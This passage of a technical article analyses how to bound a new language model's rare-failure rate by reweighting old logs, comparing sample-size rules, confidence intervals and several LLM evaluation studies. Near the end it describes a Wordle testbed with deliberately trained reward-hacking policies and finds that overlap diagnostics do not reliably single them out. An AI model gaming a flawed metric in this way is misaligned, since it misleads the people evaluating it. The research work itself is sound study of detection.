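The lognormal assumption is also optimistic. KL measures the average of log w, so it does not determine the far tail of the weights, on which a guarantee against rare failures depends. The power-law example from the earlier sections, with γ = 1.5, also has a KL of exactly 2, but the share of the new model's outputs with weights above c is 1/√c. Keeping the dropped share to 0.00001 therefore requires a cut-off of 10 billion instead of 37,000, and the number of logs needed rises from 11 billion to 3 × 10^15.

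### No method can do much better without assuming more

The two-part bound may be looser than necessary, because it counts every dropped output as harmful and adds a worst case for the outputs that remain.

To see how much room there is for improvement, suppose the developer knows the weight distribution perfectly but not which outputs are harmful. After n clean logs, any set of outputs that the old model writes with probability up to about 3/n could still be harmful, because logs this clean would occur at least 5% of the time even if it were. Among these sets, the one made up of the highest-weight outputs has the greatest probability under the new model, so an honest upper bound must be at least that probability.

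In the lognormal model, bringing this unavoidable figure down to 20 per million takes 18 million logs at a KL of 0.5, 5.9 billion at 2 and 17 trillion at 5. The two-part bound needs about twice as many. When the logs are clean, better statistics can therefore cut the number of logs needed by at most a factor of two. A larger reduction requires knowledge about harm, such as evidence that the high-weight outputs are not the harmful ones.

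### Where the dropped share comes from

In the two-part calculation, the developer knows the dropped share. In practice it has to come from somewhere.

One way to bound the share of outputs with weights above c is to run the new model and count them. This needs no labels, but such outputs are rare, so it takes many runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, showing with 97.5% confidence that the share is at most 0.00001 takes about 370,000 outputs with none above c. (The two parts of the bound must each hold with 97.5% confidence for their sum to hold with 95%.) That is more than twice the 150,000 fresh runs that would have answered the question directly. This method also doesn't help when the agent is dangerous to run at all.

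The alternative uses only the logs and needs no cut-off. The new model gives a harmless answer with probability 1 − p, which equals E0[w(1 − H)] when there is overlap. This is the mean of a non-negative quantity, so the easy lower bound applies. If the probability of a harmless answer is at least L, the failure rate is at most 1 − L. Without overlap, the weighted average understates the probability of a harmless answer, so the bound is still valid.

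This seems to get around Bahadur and Savage's result, but it requires a very large sample. The developer now has to measure a number close to 1 to within 0.00002, and every harmless log adds noise. At a KL of 0.5, the weights have a standard deviation of 1.3, which leads to the 12 billion logs in the last column of the table. Every entry in that column uses the normal approximation, which is rough at a KL of 5.

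They also assume an efficient test. The hindsight-betting bound would need 2.2 times as many logs, and Zhu and Duchi show that it loses power when the data are well behaved. They propose a second test that avoids this loss by generalising Clopper and Pearson's exact binomial test. Using the smaller of two p-values would normally break the guarantee, but they prove that a developer may do so with these two tests.

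Both the harmless-share bound and the formula for the dropped share are sensitive to errors in the recorded probabilities. If every token's log ratio is too high by 0.0001, a 500-token weight is too high by 5%. The estimated harmless share then rises by about 0.05, thousands of times the margin the developer is trying to establish. Counting fresh outputs above a cut-off is much less sensitive, because only outputs near the cut-off can be miscounted.

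### Tighter intervals and what they assume about the largest weight

Once c is fixed, the trimmed part of the bound is the mean of a variable between 0 and c, and statisticians have many intervals for such means. These intervals differ greatly when failures are rare, as with 35 million clean logs and c = 117.

| Method | What it uses | Upper bound on the trimmed part |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | the cap c only | 24,000 per million |
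| Empirical Bernstein | the cap and the sample variance | 29 per million |
| Likelihood ratio or Gaffke | the cap and every observed value | 10 per million |

Hoeffding's interval allows for the most variable distribution between 0 and c, in which half the values are 0 and half are c. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the interval can be quite conservative for other distributions. Weighted failures are an extreme case because they are nearly always zero.

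A smaller variance permits a shorter interval, but the true variance is unknown. Using the sample variance instead does not always give a valid interval, according to the same paper. Empirical Bernstein intervals therefore add a term proportional to c/n to cover the chance that the sample missed the large values. If the logs contain no failures, the sample variance is zero and only this term remains. In the usual version it is about 8.6c/n, nearly three times the rule-of-three figure.

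The likelihood-ratio bound removes that excess. It applies the lower bound's betting method to c − Z, which is never negative because Z never exceeds c. With clean logs, the bound is 3c/n.

Gaffke's method gives the same figure by a different route. For an upper bound, the developer adds one imaginary observation with the largest possible value, c, to the n real ones. The developer then averages the n + 1 values using random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. After repeating this many times with new weights, the developer takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the bound. With clean logs, only the imaginary observation contributes, and its weight exceeds 3/n about 5% of the time. This procedure produced the figure of 34 per million for the eight inherited failures.

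Gaffke only conjectured that the method was valid. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the interval for outcomes with a limited set of known values, and reports that Vlassis and Thomas have recently proved the method valid for independent non-negative observations at every sample size. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) reports that, in large samples, the interval is as short as any that is valid for every distribution on a known range.

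The betting approach also suits logs that arrive over time. If the gambler sets each stake using only earlier logs, the guarantee requires only that each observation's mean, given the past, is no larger than the candidate value. This sequential version, which Zhu and Duchi credit to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, lets a developer check the bound every day and stop when it is low enough. The developer can't do this if the stake is chosen in hindsight, because that proof assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

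Every method in the table requires the cap. None can detect from the data that a weight of a million was possible but did not occur. They shorten the trimmed part of the bound but do not change the dropped share.

### The exp(KL) rule and why it looks so much cheaper

The trillions in the table seem to conflict with a well-known result. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples to estimate an ordinary average, and that this many is enough under common conditions. At a KL of 5, this is about 148 samples.

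Their result improves on calculations based on the variance, which can greatly overstate how many samples a typical average needs. In one example, they sample the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight it to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 2.8 million samples using the variance and about 3,700 using the KL divergence. The second figure is only rough, because the log weight varies by almost 4 around its mean and each unit changes the weight by a factor of e.

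The proof that exp(KL) samples are necessary uses the average weight itself. With far fewer samples, that average probably falls well short of 1, so a developer who estimates the dropped share from such logs will find it large. The resulting upper bound is useless, but unlike the textbook interval, it isn't misleading.

The rule and the table answer different questions. In the lognormal model, the number of logs in the two-part bound can be written as

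n = 300,000 × exp(KL) × exp(4.26σ).

The first factor comes from requiring a bound at the level of 10 per million, and the second, exp(KL), is the factor of Chatterjee and Diaconis. The last factor comes from the distance between a typical output and an output in the top 0.001% by weight. At a KL of 5, the last factor is about 720,000, while exp(KL) is only 148. This is consistent with their theorem, which determines the sample size only up to a factor that depends on how much log w fluctuates.

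For rare failures, the relevant average of log w is over the new model's failures. If those failures had the same weights as its other outputs, a rate of 1 in 100,000 at a KL of 5 would require roughly 15 million logs. Even a hundred times that number would be far below 32 trillion. Most of the difference comes from not assuming that failures resemble other outputs.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since found the exact condition. In a sequence of problems where failures may become rarer as the number of logs grows, the relative error of the estimate vanishes if and only if w/(np) tends to zero for failures drawn from the new model. This means nearly all the new model's failures must have weights far below np, the number of failures expected in n fresh runs. The condition uses neither a variance nor an average of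 log w. It also explains why the calculations for rare outcomes in the previous section depended on np.

Beh and colleagues use it to compare reweighting with fresh sampling. If the old model's failure rate q is much smaller than the new model's rate p, there are always sample sizes at which fresh sampling succeeds and reweighting fails. Their proof uses a sample size of n = 1/√(pq). For the new failure in the earlier table, the new model's rate was 6 per million and the old model's was 0.0006 per million, so n is about 17 million. That many fresh runs would contain 100 failures on average, while the same number of old logs would have a 1% chance of containing one.

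Beh and colleagues show that the estimate can stay unreliable even as the number of harmful logs grows without limit, if the log weights of failures vary widely. The logs then contain many failures of the kinds the old model favoured but too few of the kinds the new model favours.

The condition does not give a developer a confidence interval, because checking it requires the weights of the new model's failures. Anyone who had a representative sample of those failures could count them instead.

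### Assuming that harm varies smoothly

The dropped share is the right allowance only if every dropped output might be harmful. An assumption about harm can reduce it.

*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* does this for treatment effects, using an ordinary interval where both treated and untreated people are plentiful and a worst-case interval for everyone else. The worst case ranges over all outcome functions that change by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's characteristics, so the outcomes of nearby people in the well-covered region restrict what the missing outcomes can be. Adding the two intervals, each with half of the allowed error, gives a cautious combined interval.

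The method can rely on its assumption for only part of the sample. An earlier approach by Armstrong and Kolesár applied the worst case to the whole sample, which gave valid but much longer intervals.

The true value of L is unknown. To judge how large it could plausibly be, the paper fits a model of the outcome where data are plentiful and measures how steeply the predicted outcome changes from person to person. One test used 539 people from a randomised trial of re-employment bonuses in Pennsylvania to simulate studies in which the people with the highest and lowest predicted effects were rarely treated. The coverage of the conventional trimmed interval fell as this group grew. With L set at the 95th percentile of the fitted slopes, the worst-case interval contained the effect in the rarely treated group in all 100 runs at each setting.

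The same calculation can show where new data would help most. In a simulation, the analyst could collect outcomes either in a gap between two well-covered regions or at the two outer edges. The worst-case calculation favoured the edges, because data on both sides already constrained the gap, whereas the treatment probabilities slightly favoured the gap. The conventional interval had 90% coverage after sampling the edges and 5% after sampling the gap. A developer who can label only a few new outputs could apply the same principle by choosing those that least resemble anything in the logs.

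Applying the bound itself to a failure rate is harder. Suppose 1% of the new model's outputs have weights above c. To keep their contribution to 10 per million, the assumption must limit their average chance of being harmful to 1 in 1,000. That requires a measure of distance between texts under which harm changes very slowly. But changing a single digit can turn a safe dosage into a lethal one, and if L is large enough to allow for such jumps, the bound again includes the full 1%. The paper also assumes two treatments and normally distributed noise, and leaves problems with many possible actions to future work.

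### Adding simulated data

Another way to fill the gap is to simulate what the logs lack. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model on half of the logged decision sequences and uses it to simulate the new policy. The simulated results are probably biased, so the method estimates the bias on the other half of the logs by subtracting simulated outcomes from reweighted real ones. It then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

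In a simulator of sepsis treatment, pooling real and simulated data without the correction gave a 95% interval that was 0.008 wide and missed the true value. The corrected interval was 1.19 wide and contained the true value, compared with a width of 1.58 for reweighting alone. In four settings, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. Each of these figures has a standard error of about three percentage points or more, because there were only 50 repetitions, or 25 in a robotics task. Where the generative model was poor, as with hospital records of potassium treatment, the simulated data did not shorten the interval.

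The guarantee for these intervals holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes bounded weights, so they are not honest in the strict sense. Mandyam and colleagues also clip the largest weights at √n where necessary and do not account for the bias this causes.

The correction can also cancel an accurate prediction when failures are rare. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts 10 failures per million, but the real logs contain none. The reweighted real outcomes are then all zero, so the correction subtracts the simulated failures from zero, and the final estimate is close to zero. Giving real logs priority over the simulator is sensible when the logs are informative, but it discards a good prediction when the new model fails in a way that doesn't appear in the old model's logs.

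## Measured weights: reweighting text written by language models

The lognormal table covered models at most 5 nats apart. Landesberg and Narayan computed weights for real answers and found more extreme values than those in the table, partly because the probabilities used to compute them were wrong.

Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 opening questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and used Llama 3.3 70B as the old model. Four other systems answered the same questions: an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they treated each system's average score as the truth, so the study measured average quality rather than rare harm. They tested 13 estimators on samples of 500 to 5,000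 prompts, giving the estimators between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores and using 50 random seeds for each setting.

Landesberg and Narayan computed the weights with teacher forcing, which means feeding the finished answer to each model and adding up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| New model | Effective sample size, raw weights | Tail index, raw weights | Effective sample size after stabilising |
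|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 1.08 | 99.0% |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 0.56 | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 0.32 | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 0.13 | 84.6% |

An identical copy should have a weight of exactly 1 for every answer and an effective sample size of 100%. For the other three systems, the raw effective sample size is equivalent to 20 to 35 answers out of 4,961.

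### Good coverage from very wide intervals

The 95% intervals contained the true average 98% of the time with raw, self-normalised weights and 99% of the time with stabilised weights. The standard errors averaged 0.18 with raw weights and 0.10 with stabilised ones, so intervals of 1.96 standard errors on either side are about 0.71 and 0.38 wide. The raw intervals are more than twice as wide as the gap between the deliberately unhelpful system, whose true average was about 0.48, and the other systems, which scored around 0.75. Raw weighting put 38% of pairs of systems in the right order and stabilised weighting 47%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

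Coverage is good here, despite the harm heavy tails do to the textbook interval, because the outcome is a quality score. A self-normalised estimate of quality is always an average of real scores, and most answers from ordinary systems score fairly similarly. Even if 30 answers carry nearly all the weight, their average is likely to be roughly right, and the spread of their scores gives a standard error well above zero.

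With a rare harm, those 30 answers would almost certainly all be harmless. If the old model fails once in 100,000 answers, 95% of samples of 4,961 logs contain no failure. In those samples the textbook interval contains only zero, so it covers a positive failure rate at most 5% of the time. These percentages come from a calculation. None of the studies of weights discussed here, including Landesberg and Narayan's, measured how often trimmed-weight intervals contain the true rate of a rare harm in language-model logs.

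In the most accurate method in the experiment, each new system answered the prompts itself, a cheap judge (GPT-4.1 nano) scored the answers, and a small set of GPT-5 scores corrected the judge. The method used no logged answers from the old model. It put 94% of pairs in the right order, with a standard error of about 0.007, and its intervals reached about 95% coverage with a bootstrap that refitted the correction each time. Adding the weighted logs through a doubly robust estimator did not improve the results. Scoring all five systems cost $4.05 with GPT-5 labels on 5% of the answers, versus $55 with labels on all of them.

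Scoring fresh answers with a cheap judge doesn't solve the rare-harm problem either. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the judge on 50 to 200 expensive labels per system. Such a check showed that the corrected judge overrated the unhelpful system's answers by 0.31 on average. But 200 labeled answers have only a 0.2% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

### What stabilising does to the weights

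The stabilised weights look healthy because the procedure makes them nearly equal, replacing each raw weight with a value predicted from the cheap judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan fit two candidate curves, one that can only rise with the score and one that can only fall, and can include a constant weight of 1 as a third candidate. They mix the candidates to minimise the variance of the final estimate and rescale the result to average 1. By default, they also shrink the weights toward 1 until their variance is at most 1.

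For weights that average 1, the effective sample size as a share of n is 1/(1 + variance). The last step therefore guarantees at least 50%, however different the two models are. For the modified system prompt, an effective sample size of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22.

If every weight were 1, the estimate for each new system would be the old model's average, and the ranking would carry no information. Nearly equal weights have almost the same effect, which probably explains the 47%. The same effect would also explain why stabilising reduced the typical error from 0.16 to 0.025 without improving the ranking. The error figures leave out the unhelpful system, and the remaining systems score about as well as the old model, so the old model's average is a good guess for all of them.

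With weights of 1, a developer looking for a new kind of failure would get the old model's failure rate. In the example with one inherited and one new failure, the estimate would be about 8 per million when the true rate is 10 per million.

The procedure also weakens the diagnostics. Landesberg and Narayan's suggested default requirements for using logs include an effective sample size of at least 30% and a tail index of at least 2. Even the identical copy fails both with raw weights, but all four systems, including the unhelpful one, pass both with stabilised weights.

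### Testing the coverage argument

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage, which they express as a lower bound on the standard error. Take a region of outputs that is typical of the new model. Let α be the share of the new model's outputs in this region and β the share of the old model's. The bound is

standard error ≥ σ · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²) / √n,

where σ² is the smallest variance that the label has for any output in the region, and χ² measures how unevenly the weights vary inside it.

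The proof starts with the weights inside the region, which average α/β under the old model. If they were all equal, their squares would contribute β · (α/β)² = α²/β to the overall mean square. Uneven weights multiply this by 1 + χ². Each squared weight also multiplies its label's noise variance, which is at least σ². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound. For example, if the region contains 90% of the new model's outputs and 1% of the old model's, α/√β is 9.

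To apply the bound, they call an output typical if its average surprisal per token (the negative log probability under the new model) is at or below the 90th percentile for the new model's own outputs. This fixes α at 0.9. They recommend against relying on logs when β is below 70%. Only the copy passed, with a β of 79.6%, although a truly identical model should have a β of 90%.

The next table splits the reported inflation of the standard error into the two factors in the bound, assuming that the inflation is their product.

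| New model | Old answers in the region, β | α/√β | Reported inflation | Remaining factor, from uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Modified system prompt | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 | 47 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 | 12 |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 | 21 |

Low coverage of the region at most doubles the standard error here. Most of the inflation comes from uneven weights inside the region, and the system with the second-best coverage, behind the copy, has the largest inflation. Errors in the probabilities also affect this part of the inflation most, as the copy's factor of 1.9 shows.

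Surprisal under the new model alone can also fail to reveal a large difference between models. Suppose the new model chooses each word from two options with equal probability, while the old model picks the first option 90% of the time. All texts of the same length have equal surprisal under the new model, so all are typical and β is 100%. But the KL divergence is 0.51 nats per word, or 51 nats after 100 words.

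The bound applies to estimates that use the true weights, so it can't explain why stabilised weights failed. Weights that all equal 1 give a small standard error at any β, but they bias the estimate.

The bound is also uninformative about rare harms. If the judge always gives the same output the same label, σ is zero and so is the bound. Even if the judge varies, σ is still zero in nearly every region, because it is the minimum over the region and nearly every region contains some plainly harmless outputs whose label never changes. The variance formula from the first section, which uses the average weight of the new model's failures, does not have this problem.

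A simulation in which Landesberg and Narayan knew the weights exactly gives better evidence for the coverage argument. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with new models that differed from the old one by a small, medium or large amount. For the two larger differences, β fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew 20 to 50 times, from about 0.02 to 0.5. Running the new model gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. In this setting, reweighting was therefore inaccurate for long sequences even with exact probabilities.

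Unlike real tokens, the simulated tokens were independent of one another. Real answers also had much higher β, between 19% and 49% for the three systems that differed from the old model. The simulation supports the claim that overlap worsens with length, but it doesn't show how fast this happens in real text.

### Tail indices below 1

Three of the four measured tail indices are below 1, which is impossible for true importance weights. True weights average 1 under the old model, or less if overlap fails, whereas a tail index γ below 1 makes the average infinite. The average of a non-negative quantity w is the area under the curve of P(w > t). If this probability falls like t^(−γ), the area between t and 10t is proportional to t^(1−γ). When γ is below 1, each further tenfold range therefore adds more area than the one before, and the total is infinite.

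One explanation is that 4,961 answers are too few to reveal the real tail. In the lognormal model, every power of the weights has a finite average, yet the largest weights in a moderate sample can resemble a power law with an exponent far below 1. Landesberg and Narayan estimate this exponent from roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the weights. If the log weights have a standard deviation of 5, their method gives about 0.59 using the top 1% and 0.48 using the top 5%. The value measured for the modified system prompt, 0.56, falls between these.

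A standard deviation of 5 corresponds to a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, or 0.025 nats per token for an answer of 500 tokens, so a small difference at each token is enough to produce such an index. By the same calculation, the index of 0.32 for the larger model corresponds to a KL divergence between 28 and 43 nats, and the index of 0.13 for the unhelpful system corresponds to one between about 170 and 260 nats.

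More data would correct the index very slowly. With a standard deviation of 5, the estimate rises above 1 only when it is based on just the largest weights, those of about two old answers in a million.

Under the same model, such a sample covers little of the new model's behaviour. The largest of 4,961 weights would typically be about 180, and 93% of the new model's outputs have weights above that. The two-part bound with its cut-off at 180 would therefore give an upper limit of at least 93% for the failure rate. The plain average of the weights would usually be around 0.07, far below 1, which would alert a developer to the problem. Self-normalising divides by that average and so removes the warning.

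The other explanation is that the computed probabilities are wrong. If so, the computed weights are not ratios of two real distributions and do not have to average 1. The copy proves that this happened to some extent, because its true weights have no tail and its index of 1.08 came entirely from errors.

Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the two problems. They argue that both matter, partly because stabilising the weights should have improved the ranking more if wrong probabilities were the only problem. That reason is weak, because weights close to 1 would rank the systems poorly whatever was wrong with the raw weights. A developer can measure the error in the probabilities directly by scoring each logged answer twice under the old model, once with the setup that will later supply the numerator and once with the setup that will supply the denominator.

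### Where wrong probabilities come from

Rescoring an answer doesn't always reproduce the probability with which the model wrote it. Computers round differently depending on the hardware and on how they batch requests, and hosting services may change their software between sampling and scoring. Landesberg and Narayan dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts because scoring failed or returned no probabilities. They found only one service hosting open models, Fireworks AI, that did teacher forcing reliably. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer it for their chat models.

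If the errors in the log weights were normal, a standard deviation of 1.16 would reduce the copy's effective sample size to 26%. Independent errors of only 0.05 per token add up to about this much over 500 tokens, making a typical weight wrong by a factor of about 3. Even if the errors in the log weights average zero, the weights are almost twice as large on average as they should be, because overestimates add more than underestimates subtract. For a common outcome, self-normalising removes most of this inflation. But when an estimate depends on three harmful logs, the errors in those three weights affect it directly.

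Tokenisation causes further mismatches. Models read and write text as tokens, and the same text can usually be split in several ways. If a model wrote a word as two tokens and the scoring software reads it as one, the software computes the probability of a different sequence. Storing the original tokens solves this when both models use the same vocabulary. If they don't, the probability of a text under the new model is a sum over all the ways of splitting it, which is rarely practical to compute.

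Sampling rules change the probabilities much more. Under top-p sampling, a service sorts the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%, and gives all others a probability of zero. It then scales up the kept tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. If the kept tokens add up to 98% on average before scaling, the old model's real probability for a 500-token answer is about 24,000 times what plain rescoring gives, so plain rescoring makes the weight too large by the same factor. If the new model uses the same rule, the two corrections cancel only partly, because each model keeps a different set of tokens.

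The zeros cause a different problem by breaking overlap. If the old model's rule would have removed 1% of the new model's tokens, only 0.7% of the new model's 500-token answers could have come from the old model, and no number of logs will contain the rest. Rare failures that begin with an unlikely word may be especially affected, because top-p sampling removes such words. The calculation also has to include temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the old model gives each prompt a single answer, and every other answer has a probability of zero.

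Zeros in the new model's distribution are harmless. If the new model can't produce a logged answer, its weight is correctly zero.

Finally, one set of logs may come from several versions of the old model. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) discusses this problem for training systems, where one version may even begin an answer that a later version finishes. For answers written entirely by one version, the paper describes a standard solution from the sampling literature, which is to divide the new model's probability by the average of all the old versions' probabilities, counting each version in proportion to its share of the logs.

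Computing weights against the mixture of versions that produced the logs can help a developer considerably. If half the logs come from a version that never fails in a certain way and half from one that fails in that way exactly as the new model does, each such failure has a weight of 2. The developer must score every log under every version, so old versions have to remain available.

### Weighting by meaning

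If exact texts rarely overlap, one option is to describe outputs more coarsely, for instance by their meaning. The method then needs to know only how often each model produces each kind of output. This gives the right failure rate if outputs of the same kind are equally likely to be harmful whichever model wrote them. The bias is

Σ P1(kind) · (harm rate of that kind under the new model − harm rate under the old model),

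where the sum runs over all kinds and P1(kind) is the share of the new model's outputs of that kind. If a new failure looks like an ordinary kind of output, the method misses all of it.

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, uses meaning in this way. It needs labelled answers from the old model and unlabelled answers from the new one, but no probabilities. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. OTROPE then weights the old answers so that they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance the weighted old points would have to move to match the new ones.

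The solution to the basic form of this problem gives each labelled old answer a weight equal to the fraction of new answers that are closer to it than to any other labelled old answer. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the solution, which spreads each new answer's share of the weight over several nearby old answers.

The final estimate starts with predictions for the new answers from a group of small language models acting as judges. It then adds the weighted average of the judges' errors on the old answers, which have human labels. The method has the structure of a doubly robust estimator but uses a different kind of weight.

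Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preference data, using it to estimate how often a system's answers beat those of other models. The table gives average absolute errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the small judges' verdicts are combined with learned weights.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights only | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
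| Judges with importance-weighted correction | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Judges with unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.164 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, though its results varied considerably across the ten repetitions of each setting. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard deviation was 0.077, larger than the gap between OTROPE and the other corrected estimates. The comparison also provides little evidence about exact importance weights, because token probabilities were unavailable and Xiang and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old answers from new ones.

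The gain came from combining reweighting by meaning with the judges. In the last setting, reweighting the human labels by meaning without the judges gave an error of 0.258, hardly better than the estimated importance weights, and the judges alone gave 0.256. The combination gave 0.071. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the judges' errors vary more smoothly with meaning than the labels do, so an old answer with a similar meaning predicts the error better than it predicts the label. The choice of embedding mattered less. With simple word and phrase counts instead of a neural embedding, OTROPE was still best or tied for best in three of four comparisons.

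The proof that OTROPE converges uses assumptions that are much easier to accept for average preference than for rare harm. The old model must produce answers close in meaning to any the new model gives. The judges' error must also change at a bounded rate with distance in the space of meanings, which the earlier example of a changed digit in a dosage can violate. The rate of convergence depends on a further condition about how densely the old answers fill that space. With n labels and d0 effective dimensions, one part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d0), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many labels. OTROPE also converges without good weights if the judges become accurate for every possible answer, but the judges alone would then be enough to measure the failure rate.

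The smallest error in the table, 0.010, is 1,000 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a set of 1,600 labelled old answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a failure. If it contains none, the nearest labelled neighbour of every harmful new answer is harmless, so the correction can't reveal harm that the judges overlooked.

### Small sets of actions

Weights are much less extreme when the new policy only chooses among a few actions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, the policies being compared choose among eight actions, each combining a tool choice (search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool) with a brief or detailed answer. The language model that writes the text stays the same.

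The pilot had 350 turns from seven users, so the 0.29% clipping rate mentioned earlier is one turn. Besides leaving the text out of the weights, the design kept them small in two ways. It treated each turn as a separate decision, so the weights didn't multiply over a conversation. The policy that always uses a tool also chose tool types in the same proportions as the logs, which preserved overlap.

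The results were imprecise even though the weights were small. The estimated value of always using a tool was 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The system had not recorded its action probabilities, so the researchers fitted them afterwards. For the choice of tool, the fitted probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. The method suits a developer who wants to change when an agent uses its tools. It cannot evaluate a new model that also writes different text, because the same action may then have different consequences.

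A small set of actions is not enough when decisions follow one another. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that chooses treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a language model proposes some of the 25 possible combinations of five levels of fluids and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, and a separate program picks one. The researchers can compute the exact probability of each choice the system makes, but they had to estimate the probabilities of the clinicians' choices in the records.

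The 500 test patients had about ten decisions each, and a patient's weight is the product of the ratios for those decisions. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to about 1,000. Pei and colleagues clipped each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. Even after clipping, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two thirds of the total weight.

Pei and colleagues trained a separate numerical model to copy the clinicians' recorded treatments. Clipping affected only 0.19% of its ratios, but its effective sample size was still only 2.46, because it differed slightly from the fitted model of the clinicians at each decision and those differences multiplied.

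Despite this, the reported interval for the system's value was fairly narrow, from 0.76 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimator is doubly robust and relies heavily on a model of patients' outcomes. The bootstrap kept that model fixed, so the interval leaves out the model's uncertainty. The bootstrap also usually fails when weights are heavy-tailed. For a policy that chooses treatments at random, the same estimator gave −1.50, which is below the lowest possible value. A second estimate, from the outcome model alone, also put the proposed system ahead of the clinicians, but both estimates use the same predictions.

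At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues enforced overlap by blending each proposed policy with the clinicians' own choices until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size on validation patients was at least 10%. The estimated improvement was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This estimate is more credible, but it applies to the blended policy. A developer could likewise estimate the failure rate of a system that usually answers with the old model and occasionally with the new one, but this would not be the rate they need if the new model will replace the old one completely.

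### Loss of overlap as a warning sign

If weights collapse when behaviour changes, the collapse might help to identify dangerous changes. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* investigates this with a small language model that plays Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from clues about its letters. The model chooses from 156 words, so the weights are exact. The old policy gives every word at least a small probability.

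The dangerous policies in this experiment are reward hackers, which score higher on a flawed measure of progress but lower on a stricter measure that also counts how quickly they solve each game. Seven attempts to produce this behaviour by ordinary training failed, so the author had the model imitate a script that exploits the flaw. Judged only by the share of games solved, the strongest hacker looked better than the model it started from (64.5% compared with 53%), but it played so slowly that its stricter score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

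The effective sample size, as a share of the sample, was 0.00 for every hacker evaluated from the logs. Reweighting worked well for a harmless variant that stayed close to the old policy, giving an estimate of 0.397 against directly measured values of about 0.385 to 0.401. But the best of the genuinely improved policies also lost overlap, with an effective sample size of 0.03. The author also tested six diagnostics against a harmless policy whose weights varied as much as a hacker's, and none singled out hacking.

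The policies were easier to tell apart by how often they made choices to which the old policy gave only its minimum probability. Such choices made up at most 5% of the total for the harmless policies, 12% for one that had simply become worse, and 15% to 16% for the hackers. For a language model, the closest counterpart to this share is the dropped share from the two-part bound.

The experiment used one training seed and one game, and the author treats the pattern as a candidate, not a detector. One hacker passed the initial checks but failed when the author repeated the test, so the author withdrew it. The author also did not build a hacker that stays within the old policy's usual behaviour, or a harmless policy that behaves very differently from the old one, and either could break the pattern.

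A loss of overlap is therefore a reason to test a new model directly, but not evidence that the model is harmful. Intact overlap is even less informative about rare harms, because a new failure at a rate of 6 per million is too rare to noticeably change either the average weight or the share of unusual choices.

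## Experiments that sample harmful outputs on purpose

In most research on rare events, the researcher chooses the model that produces the samples, called the sampler here. Reweighting can then require far fewer samples than running the model under evaluation, called the target. A developer with old logs can't choose the sampler. In the experiments below, researchers build a sampler that fails often and reweight its outputs to a safer target. These experiments show how well reweighting can work and which of its advantages old logs lack.

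### The ideal sampler

The ideal sampler produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. If p is the target's failure rate, the sampler gives each harmful output y the probability π1(y | x)/p and each harmless output zero. Every weight then equals p, so a single sample gives the exact failure rate. For the four-output table in the first section, this sampler would produce C 60% of the time and D 40%, each with a weight of 0.015. Nobody can build it directly, because its formula contains p, which is unknown.

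Yang and colleagues split the variance of a reweighted estimate into two parts that show how far a real sampler is from this ideal:

variance = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

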